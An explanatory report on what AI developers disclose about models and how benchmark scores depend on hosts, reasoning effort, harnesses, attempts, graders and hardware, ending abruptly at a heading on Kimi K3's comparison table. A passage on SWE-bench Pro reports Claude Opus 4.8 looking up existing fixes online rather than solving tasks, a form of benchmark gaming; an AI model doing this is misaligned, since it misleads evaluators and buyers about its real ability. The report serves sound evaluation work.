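# Transparency standards for comparing AI models: training data, evaluation settings, cost and safety testing

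## What outsiders need to know before they compare two models

A transparency standard for AI models is a rule or convention about what a developer should publish when it releases a model, so that outsiders can check its claims. The models discussed here are large language models, which are programs that read and write text. Newer ones also interpret images and operate computers. A release usually comes with test scores, a price list and some account of safety testing, nearly all of it produced by the developer. Buyers and journalists then compare those figures with ones that a rival obtained using different methods.

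A typical comparison appeared in July 2026, after the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released a model named Kimi K3. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency, K3 cost a third as much to use as Claude Fable 5, from the US company Anthropic, and delivered "comparable coding performance". Anyone who wants to check such a sentence has to find out:

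- which model, in which version, the testers used;
- what the developer trained it on, and whether the test questions were in the training data;
- how the testers ran it, with which tools and how much room to reason;
- what a finished piece of work cost, as opposed to a unit of text;
- which safety tests the developer ran, on which version, and with what result.

Model names can be misleading. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash, it announced that from 14 September it would send all requests for the older V4-Pro to the new model (DeepSeek, 2026). A tester who missed the notice and ran "V4-Pro" through DeepSeek's service later that month would have published V4.1-Flash's scores under V4-Pro's name. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Mythos 5.2 is Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and only organisations that pass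 a verification programme can buy it, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the vendors' own announcements. A Mythos score on a hacking test is therefore poor evidence of how Fable will perform for ordinary customers.

### How developers build a reasoning model, and how testers run it

Most leading models of 2026 are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training starts with pretraining. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, to reduce the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power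 the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) gives a figure of 36 trillion tokens for a Southeast Asian model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The result of pretraining is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers occasionally publish base models, as Baidu did in November 2026 with ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base.

Post-training is everything the developer does to the model after the initial training. Part of it is showing the model examples of good answers. The part that matters most for reasoning models is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a simple program that checks the answer or runs the code. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains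 in ability increasingly come from post-training techniques. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, as K3 with far more computing power used for post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

A developer could publish a complete list of its pretraining text and still leave out the practice tasks and graders. These may explain a model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) better than the text does, since a model that has practised on very similar tasks will probably do better on the benchmark than on other work. Few developers release such material. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, noted that Xiaomi had published some of the practice environments for its MiMo-V2.6 model, and called this rare for a model of that size.

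A trained model reasons first, then produces its answer one token at a time. More reasoning takes more computing power and often gives better results, especially on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science, according to Bengio and colleagues. Developers let customers adjust this through a setting called reasoning effort, but they name its levels differently. OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has five levels, from "low" to "max". Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has three, and according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*, Alibaba's service converts other companies' level names to its own, turning "medium" into "high" and "max" into "xhigh". A tester who sets every model to "medium" to make the comparison fair will therefore run Qwen4-Max at "high".

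The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages how much of the earlier work it can still see, and carries out its actions. Tools alone can reverse a ranking. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives Moonshot's results for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many disciplines. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beats K3.1 Pro 59.8 to 51.1 without tools, but K3.1 Pro wins 70.0 to 67.7 with them, so each company could truthfully advertise a lead.

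Knowing which benchmark was used is also not enough to compare two models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Opus 5.5 scores 66.4 and K3.1 Pro scores 65.7 in Moonshot's table. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that in Alibaba's launch charts, Opus 5.5 scores 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 scores 67.2. The gap is less than one point in Moonshot's table and more than seven in Alibaba's charts. Different effort levels or harnesses could explain this, and so could fallback, in which a triggered safeguard passes a request to another, usually weaker, model.

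Prices need the same care, because a single model can have several rates and models differ in how many tokens they use. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that DeepSeek's off-peak rates for V4.1-Flash are $0.15 per million input tokens for new text but $0.003 for text the service has recently processed and stored, a fiftyfold difference. Every rate doubles at peak hours. On the KingBench 4 test, GLM-5.4 from the Chinese developer Z.ai used about 15 times as many tokens as Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. Even at a tenth of Gemini 4 Neon's price per token, GLM-5.4 would have cost more on that test.

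Safety claims are even harder to check from outside. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse, and it has shared a measurement of the effect. The released model solves 81% of the problems in a test named xdev-bench-hard, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Many developers disclose less than this. But the test is Moonshot's own, and outsiders have no way to judge how dangerous a model that solves 81% of it might be.

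### Where developers put this information

The oldest of the usual documents is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). The proposed card is a structured sheet that accompanies a trained model and gives its version, its intended and unsuitable uses, the data and measures used to evaluate it, results for relevant groups of people, and known limitations. The format has spread, but many cards are incomplete. In 2024, Weixin Liang and co-authors examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact were among the least often completed. The AI Research Center's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (2026) cites that study to support its sensible warning that a card is a disclosure by its author, not a certification.

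A system card originally covered the whole product that a customer uses, not just a model. The difference matters for a product like OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, which combined a fast model, a reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose among them. The evaluations in its system card concentrated on particular models. Anthropic uses the term for a document on a model's abilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it, and this is now the common meaning. Some developers call such a document a model card, or put the material in a technical report, which mainly describes how they designed and trained the model. A model may launch without any of these documents. TecAdmin noted at the time that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max without a technical report or a model card.

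Third parties run benchmark leaderboards, which test many models with one procedure and rank them. Using one procedure avoids many of the problems caused by differing settings, but ranks quickly become outdated. Kimi K3 ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Moonshot writes that K3.1 Pro "matches or approaches" the strongest closed models on benchmarks. Agent Arena, which estimates performance from users' confirmations, complaints and corrections and from failed commands in real working sessions, ranked it 13th of all models and first among those with downloadable weights, based on more than 17,500 sessions. Both findings can be right because leaderboards measure different things. Developers may also train on a leaderboard's questions,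 and PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported that Artificial Analysis has rebuilt its index to prevent this for most of the test.

### Three audiences for disclosure

Some information should be checked but not published. If a developer published the prompts that drew weapons advice out of its model, it would give them to people who might misuse them, and published benchmark questions may end up in the next model's training data. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration has accepted that some information should go only to trusted parties or to government, and the AI Research Center endorses this position with conditions.

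To interpret a claim about a model, the public needs the exact version, the settings, the price, and a description of each safety test and its result. A regulator has to establish whether the developer obeyed the law, so it may need records that competitors should not see, such as the sources of the training data. A trusted evaluator, which is an outside organisation that tests a model confidentially, needs access more than documents. It needs access above all to the model itself, sometimes with the safeguards switched off, and also to the raw records of the developer's own tests.

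Confidentiality can also hide the fact that a developer never ran a test. The AI Research Center proposes a remedy that takes little effort, which is for the developer to state publicly what kind of information it is withholding, why, who may review it, and whether an unpublished result exists. Readers then depend on the evaluator's word, so they also need to know who paid the evaluator and whether it was free to publish.

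### Open weights and transparency

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Companies and newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", but in AI that phrase mostly refers to the weights, as People's Daily Online explains. Developers usually do not publish the training data and methods, as CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026) points out.

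The main advantage of open weights for checking a claim is that an outsider can rerun a test next year on the same files. With a closed model, the developer decides how long that remains possible. According to TecAdmin, OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat their published scores through its service. Open weights also let testers retrain a model or examine its internals. They do not show what the developer trained it on, which safety tests the developer ran or what the results were. Testers can still get conflicting results on an open-weight model, as they have with DeepSeek V4.

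K3.1 Pro is so large that many outsiders will rent it from a hosting company, and they will then have to trust that company's settings. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for any one token. By ITHome's figures, the files take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and about 1.4 terabytes even with strong compression. The downloadable version is about 1.56 terabytes and needs a server with around eight specialised Nvidia processors, according to CafeF. Moonshot began selling access on 23 October but did not release the weights until 4 November, so nobody outside the company could run the model independently during the twelve days when the launch scores were making news.

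Developers decide separately whether to release a model's weights and whether to disclose its training data. Brand and Lambert note that Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models together with most of their training data. A detailed system card for a closed model may well contain more information about safety testing than a page of scores for an open-weight model.

### The main developers in December 2026

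Most leading US models are closed, while many leading Chinese models are open-weight. Flagship models now change every few weeks. Z.ai's latest, for instance, dates from 23 November, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026).

| Developer | Leading model | Launch (2026) | Weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Closed | TecAdmin |
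| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Closed | TecAdmin |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | Closed | TecAdmin |
| Reflection (US) | Beam 1.0 | By October | Open | Brand and Lambert |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1-Flash | September, revised in October | Open | Brand and Lambert |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | Open since 4 November | Metro Libre |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.4 | 23 November | Promised after safety work | Mynavi News |
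| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Closed | Stan |
| Mistral (France) | Large 4 | By November | Open | PYMNTS |

Contrary to the general pattern, some American companies publish open weights and some Chinese models are closed. Meta was for years the main American publisher of open weights, with its Llama models, until it released the closed Muse Spark in April 2026 (City News Service, *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open*, 2026). Reflection and Nvidia have since taken over part of that role. Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed, as it did with most earlier Max models. The previous one, Qwen3.8-Max, was the first in the line to have its weights published, according to a post on a Korean developers' forum (*Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, 2026). Alibaba still promises open weights for smaller Qwen4 models.

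Licences have also tightened. DeepSeek lets anyone use V4.1-Flash under the permissive MIT licence, but Moonshot requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to K3.1 Pro and take in more than $20 million a year. Z.ai dropped the MIT licence with GLM-5.3 and now requires a security review from hosting providers with revenue above $10 billion. According to Xataka, it launched GLM-5.4 without releasing the weights, saying when it would release them or publishing benchmark results. Customers such as the bank Revolut, which had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers, cannot switch to the new model until Z.ai releases the weights.

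## Reporting the settings behind a benchmark score

A benchmark score comes from one or a few runs under settings the tester chose. When Moonshot and Alibaba published different Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for Claude Opus 5.5, both may have reported their results accurately. To decide which score to use, a reader has to know how each company ran the test.

Two recent guides list what a report should include. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside testers. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union wrote it as part of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers*, by the EvalEval Coalition of academic and industry researchers, is a checklist for companies that publish scores. The table below combines their advice and adds hardware limits.

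| Setting | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version identifier and date of the test |
| Host | Who ran the model, through which interface, at what numerical precision |
| Reasoning effort | The level chosen, or the limit on reasoning tokens |
| Sampling | Temperature and the maximum number of tokens per reply |
| Prompt | Full text, including standing instructions and worked examples |
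| Harness and tools | Name, version, list of tools, internet access |
| Budget | Token budget, time limit, memory and processors |
| Benchmark | Version, subset, number of tasks attempted |
| Attempts | Number per task and how the tester combined them |
| Grader | Program, person or model, with its version |
| Uncertainty | A standard error or confidence interval, and what it covers |
| Refusals and failed runs | How many, how the tester scored them, which safeguards were on |

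### Model version, host and precision

For a closed model, the version identifier usually shows which model the tester used, unless the developer redirects requests, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro. An open-weight model needs more detail because many companies host it, and not all of them run it the same way. For example, some hosts save memory by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so this rounds the parameters heavily and can change the model's answers.

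The research organisation Epoch AI measured how much the host affects a model's score by running several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. It kept everything else constant and averaged four runs per host. Scores differed between hosts for every model. Most of the cases that Epoch AI could explain had causes other than rounding. Some hosts rejected requests because they were too busy, some returned empty or truncated replies, and some enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. Hosts also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, then a new model, than with the established Qwen3. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so tests through third-party hosts in the week after a launch will tend to understate the performance of Chinese models.

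The interface can also affect the score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test, between its own interface and the generic one most hosts offer. For OpenAI's models, the reported gain on a coding test from using the company's newer interface was at most 3%.

Moonshot responded to this problem in 2025 with a vendor verifier for its Kimi K2 model. The program sends the same requests to each host and checks whether the model calls tools when it should and in a valid format. It uses Moonshot's own service as the reference. This is a good check for broken hosting, but a host could pass it and still give worse answers.

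The International Network's guide similarly recommends that testers run a small sample first and investigate if the results are far from the developer's published score. This catches faulty hosts, but a tester who keeps looking for faults until the scores match gives up some independence and will have trouble noticing when a developer's score is too high.

### Reasoning effort, sampling and prompt

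Reasoning effort is probably the most important setting for a reasoning model. The model does not always use the level that a tester requests, as Alibaba's conversion of level names shows. Epoch AI found a worse case with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. One host did not receive the effort setting correctly from the service that relayed the requests, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Reporting the average number of reasoning tokens along with the level would expose this kind of error.

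Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature T, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely token. Repeated runs can still differ because hosts process many customers' requests in batches, which slightly changes the arithmetic.

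Reasoning usually counts towards the maximum number of tokens, and a model that reaches the limit before it has answered gets no credit. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA-Diamond questions, and Epoch AI had to exclude several hosts whose limits were lower.

Prompts used to have large effects on scores in simple question-and-answer tests, but now have smaller ones. Epoch AI found that four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond each worded the prompt differently, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that spread could be due to chance.

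Testers may also tune a prompt to a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning and final scoring on the same questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. As a rule of thumb, it suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the set and keeping the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Developers rarely report such a split in their launch tables.

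### Harness, tools and computing limits

On tests where a model works as an agent, the choice of harness can change a score by more than the gap between rival models. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software. Changing only the harness changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI.

Running every model in the same harness works well enough for many purposes, and it stops each developer from adjusting its harness until the score looks good. However, a shared harness may suit one model better than another, and customers often use a model in its developer's own harness. The International Network's guide sensibly recommends that graders and scoring rules always be identical across models, but allows prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to find the best each model can do. A developer comparing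 its own model with a rival's should ideally publish results from both a shared harness and the best harness for each model, and say how much work went into tuning each one.

Internet access is part of the harness too. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant and its own models, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved at maximum effort, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor has a commercial interest in such tests, but its own model's score fell more than Opus's. Some of the drop may come from blocking legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

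Hardware limits have a smaller effect that is easier to overlook. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six memory and processor settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Under the strictest setting, the test system stopped any task that exceeded the recommended resources even for a moment, and 5.8% of runs failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limits, 0.5% failed for that reason, and the model scored 6 percentage points higher.

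Most of that gain came from letting the model use approaches that need a lot of memory, not from preventing crashes. Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources made crashes rarer but hardly changed the score, because most of the interrupted runs were going to fail anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than crashes declined, because the model could now do things like install a large set of statistical software before starting on the problem. On one task, models that did this under tight limits ran out of memory during installation, while models that wrote the mathematics from scratch were unaffected. Generous limits therefore favour some models over others, as well as raising scores overall.

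On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times the usual memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard gaps below 3 points until they know the hardware settings matched. By that standard, the 0.7-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in Moonshot's Terminal-Bench results means very little. Anthropic ran these experiments rigorously only on its own models, so the figures for other models might differ.

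Token budgets and time limits deserve the same attention. An agent with a larger token budget can try more approaches, and a time limit penalises a model whose host is slow. Anthropic's staff have noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, but they have not measured the effect.

### Benchmark version and subset

Benchmarks change after publication as maintainers correct faulty tasks and testers leave out tasks they cannot run. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of problems with its infrastructure. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on the missing 23, and that range is wide enough to change its place in a ranking.

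Errors in the tasks can be a bigger problem than omissions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If most of those tasks reject correct solutions, a model would be unlikely to score far above 70% without seeing the expected fix. Opus 4.8's scores of 87.1% with open internet access and 73.0% without it would fit that explanation. A score on a repaired version of the benchmark would not be comparable with either of these scores.

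### One attempt, many attempts and voting

Testers often let a model attempt each task several times, and they have several ways of turning the attempts into a score:

- **pass@1** is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over all tasks. Testers may estimate it from many attempts.
- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- **Majority voting** takes the most common answer among k attempts and grades only that one.
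- **pass^k** is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

Suppose that a benchmark has two yes-or-no questions. On each attempt, a model has a 90% chance of answering question A correctly and a 40% chance of answering question B correctly. If its attempts are independent, three attempts per question give these results:

| Measure | Question A | Question B | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
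| pass@3 | 99.9% | 78.4% | 89.2% |
| Majority of 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| pass^3 | 72.9% | 6.4% | 39.7% |

For a question with success chance p, pass@3 is 1 − (1 − p)³ and pass^3 is p³. A majority vote is right when at least two of the three attempts are right, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Voting helps on question A and hurts on question B, where the model is usually wrong. Voting tends to help more on questions with many possible answers, because the wrong answers often differ from one another.

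The same model could therefore appear in a table with 40%, 65% or 89%. A reader cannot convert one measure into another from the headline figure alone. Applying the pass@3 formula to the average of 65% gives about 96%, which is too high because the formula applies to each question separately. This is a good reason to publish results for individual tasks.

Pass@k is also realistic only when somebody can recognise the correct attempt. A programmer with reliable automated tests can do this, but a patient who receives four different medical answers probably can't. Majority voting needs no answer key, but the customer pays for all k attempts, so a majority-vote score should include their total cost.

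For unattended work, consistency matters more than the best attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models scored 96–98% on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% (ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%) when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

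Some of that drop is expected, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each try would succeed on all four independent tries about 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than an ordinary sample of easy questions, because the researchers kept an initial question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had failed it at least once. The 85.8% is therefore not a success rate for everyday tasks. The differences between models are more informative. The gap between best-case and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across models.

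Repeated attempts can also show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time or fails unpredictably. An agent with a pass@1 of 70% might always solve 70% of the tasks and never solve the rest, or it might have a 70% chance on every task. Its pass^5, the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed, is 70% in the first case and 17% in the second. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues on this basis that several runs per task should be a basic requirement, whereas the US draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The commenters ran each task five times in a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that reliability improved only marginally between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily.

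### Graders, error bars and failed runs

A grader decides whether an attempt succeeded. Anthropic distinguishes between the record of what an agent did and the outcome, which is the state of the world at the end of the attempt. A model acting as a travel agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. A grader that reads only the final message will pass some runs that a check of the database would fail.

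When no program can check an answer, testers often use another language model as the grader. Some tests, including tau-bench, also use a second model to play the customer. The choice of that model can have a sizeable effect on the score, according to Epoch AI. Testers should name the model and, if it graded answers, report how often it agreed with human graders on a sample. A developer that uses its own model as the grader should disclose this.

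Error bars show how much a score could change by chance. For a benchmark with n questions and a score of p, a simple estimate of the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 71% to 83%. If two models answered separate samples of that size, their scores would need to differ by about 8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing their answers question by question usually reduces the difference needed, which is another use for task-level results.

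That formula treats the questions as a sample from a larger set of possible questions. Results can also vary by chance when a model attempts the same question again. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. The pass@1 score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Even at temperature 0, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 points. An advertised improvement of 2 or 3 points is therefore weak evidence of a real difference if the developer ran each model only once.

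Some methods are better than the simple formula. A February 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards agency, uses generalised linear mixed models, which are statistical models that can account for differences between questions as well as between the systems being tested. In many cases, this method gave more precise estimates of uncertainty for 22 language models on three benchmarks. But no statistical method can correct for a poor harness or a faulty host, and error bars normally don't include their effects.

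Testers need an explicit rule for scoring failed runs. Suppose a tester sends 100 tasks, 10 of them time out, and the model solves 63 of the other 90. The score is 63% if timeouts count as failures and 70% if the tester leaves them out. In its study of hosts, Epoch AI counted errors as failures after up to three retries, because it was measuring the hosts. On its public leaderboard, it normally repeats runs until the errors are gone, which is the better rule for measuring a model.

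How to score a refusal depends on what the test measures. In a test of the product, a refusal should count as a failure, because a customer who asks for help with a security problem and is refused gets nothing useful. In a test of what the underlying model could do, counting refusals as failures would make a well-guarded model look less capable than it is. Testers should publish the number of refusals and state whether safeguards were on and whether a fallback model answered any of the requests.

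### Two disputed scores from 2025

A well-known dispute over OpenAI's o3 model shows how much evaluation settings can matter. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, it announced a score of more than 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI had assembled. No other model had then passed 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own test.

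Several settings differed between the two tests. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal harness or more computing power for reasoning, and the tests used different versions of the benchmark, with 180 and 290 problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model, and an OpenAI employee said that the company had optimised it for speed and practical use. OpenAI had disclosed part of the explanation, since its original chart included a lower result, close to Epoch AI's, for a run with less computing power. But people repeated the higher result, which came from a system that customers could not buy.

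The dispute over Meta's Llama 4 was only about the model version. LMArena ranked models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which they preferred. In April 2025 Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on this leaderboard. Meta had submitted an "experimental" version optimised for conversation, which was different from the downloadable one, and its announcement mentioned this in small print. After complaints, LMArena said Meta should have been clearer. LMArena also changed its rules and added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd. Open weights made the problem easier to confirm, since anyone could run the released model and see that it behaved differently.

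### The Evaluation Cards audit

These two cases became public because outsiders retested the models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) reports how often the public record allows such a check. It combines about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and its website shows what is missing from each result.

The system gives each score a path with five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite index if there is one, the individual benchmark, a subset of it, and the metric. For example, the path for a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" is the MATH family, the Artificial Analysis collection, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced mathematics subset, and accuracy. Another score labeled "MATH" may have a different path, in which case the two scores are not directly comparable.

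The website then attaches four signals to the results. *Reproducibility* shows whether the basic settings needed to repeat a test are available. *Reporting completeness* is the share of 28 descriptive fields filled in for a benchmark, including its purpose and known limitations. *Provenance* shows whether the developer or someone else reported the score. *Comparability* flags scores that differ by more than 5% between setups or reporters.

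Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic field needed to reproduce the result. The maximum number of tokens was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its descriptive fields filled in. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so there was no other party's result to compare it with.

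The researchers also looked at 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric. In 94 of them, or 51.9%, the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. These groups are a tiny part of the collection, and among all pairs with more than one type of reporter, the audit found that scores diverged in a much smaller share, 7.2%. The threshold also doesn't account for chance, and on a benchmark as small as GPQA-Diamond, two properly conducted runs can easily differ by that much. The 51.9% is good evidence that scores from different organisations are often not interchangeable, but it does not show that any of the scores were wrong.

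The finding about missing settings has a more important limitation, because the audit can only measure the records it collected from existing testing software, leaderboards and volunteers. If a developer gives its settings in a footnote, as Moonshot did for Kimi K3, but the record contains only the score, the audit counts the settings as missing. For 180 pairs with results from both developers and outsiders, the developers' records contained an average of 0.0% of the basic fields, and the outsiders' contained 16.6%. The developers' average of zero may reflect how the collection handles their documents as much as what those documents contain.

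The audit is also too lenient in requiring only the temperature and maximum tokens for an ordinary benchmark. A result could pass without any record of the reasoning effort, which usually matters more than temperature for today's models.

### Competing reporting formats

Several groups have proposed standard formats for this information, with similar names but different purposes. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary that a developer fills in for a model. Every Eval Ever is a machine-readable format for individual test runs, and it supplied the run data for the Evaluation Cards audit. Eval Factsheets (Florian Bordes and four colleagues, December 2025) is a questionnaire about a benchmark or other evaluation method. NIST AI 800-2 is a set of recommended practices and does not include a form to fill in.

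| Format | Subject of a record | Main contents | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | One model | Modalities, languages, scores with metric and prompting method, safety results, outside risk assessments | Its designers, in three case studies |
| Eval Factsheets | One evaluation method | Origin, scope, structure, method, evidence of reliability | Intended for benchmark creators |
| Every Eval Ever | One test run | Score, tester's relationship to the developer, sampling settings, prompt, reasoning setting | Contributors to a shared database; the Evaluation Cards website |
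| NIST AI 800-2 | A testing project | Practices for choosing, running, analysing and reporting tests | Intended for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside testers |

The example EvalCards show how a common form exposes gaps. The card for OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a small American open model, gives a metric for all nine of its ability scores. The card for Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B-Base gives no metric for six of its eleven ability scores and reports no safety results. Neither card lists an outside risk assessment. Two models are far too few to support a conclusion about countries, but a buyer could use the cards to see what to ask each developer. The format's weakness is that it has no required field for reasoning effort, harness or token budget, so a developer could complete an EvalCard for a modern agent and leave out the settings that matter most.

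Every Eval Ever comes closer to providing what a tester needs to repeat a run, and it can import results automatically from common testing software. This is a practical advantage because, Reuel and colleagues argue, forms and checklists duplicate work and developers have historically not adopted them widely. But their audit shows that automatic import can omit footnotes. The obvious solution is for developers to publish the machine-readable file themselves, next to the table of scores.

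The US government's document has the most official standing, although it is voluntary. NIST announced the first public draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* on 30 January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to Princeton University, the draft advises testers to consider publishing results for individual tasks, describes the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice, and calls for qualified claims. It also covers AI agents, while the International Network's guide leaves most agent-specific problems to other documents.

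In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its own guide on NIST's work, and the guide still referred to the January draft. The network includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya as well as Western governments, but not China. Chinese developers can still follow the advice, and most of it takes little work because a developer's own test logs already record the harness version, token limits and number of attempts.

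## Checking a developer's comparison table: Kimi K3

Moonshot published two versions of its table comparing Kimi K3 with five rival models. The first appeared in the Kimi K3 launch post in mid-July 2026. The revised version is in the Kimi K3 model card, which accompanies the downloadable weights and includes scores dated 23 July. It has 45 rows and compares K3 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. All six models now have successors, but the table's footnotes are detailed enough to show how to check such a comparison.

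Xinhua's statement that K3's coding performance was comparable to Fable 5's can be checked against the table. Fable 5 scores higher in six of the nine coding rows. K3 leads on ProgramBench (77.8 to 76.8), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (88.3 to 88.0) and SWE-Marathon (42.0 to 35.0), but there are reasons to doubt all three leads. Moonshot made a more modest claim than Xinhua, writing in the launch post that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

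### What Moonshot disclosed

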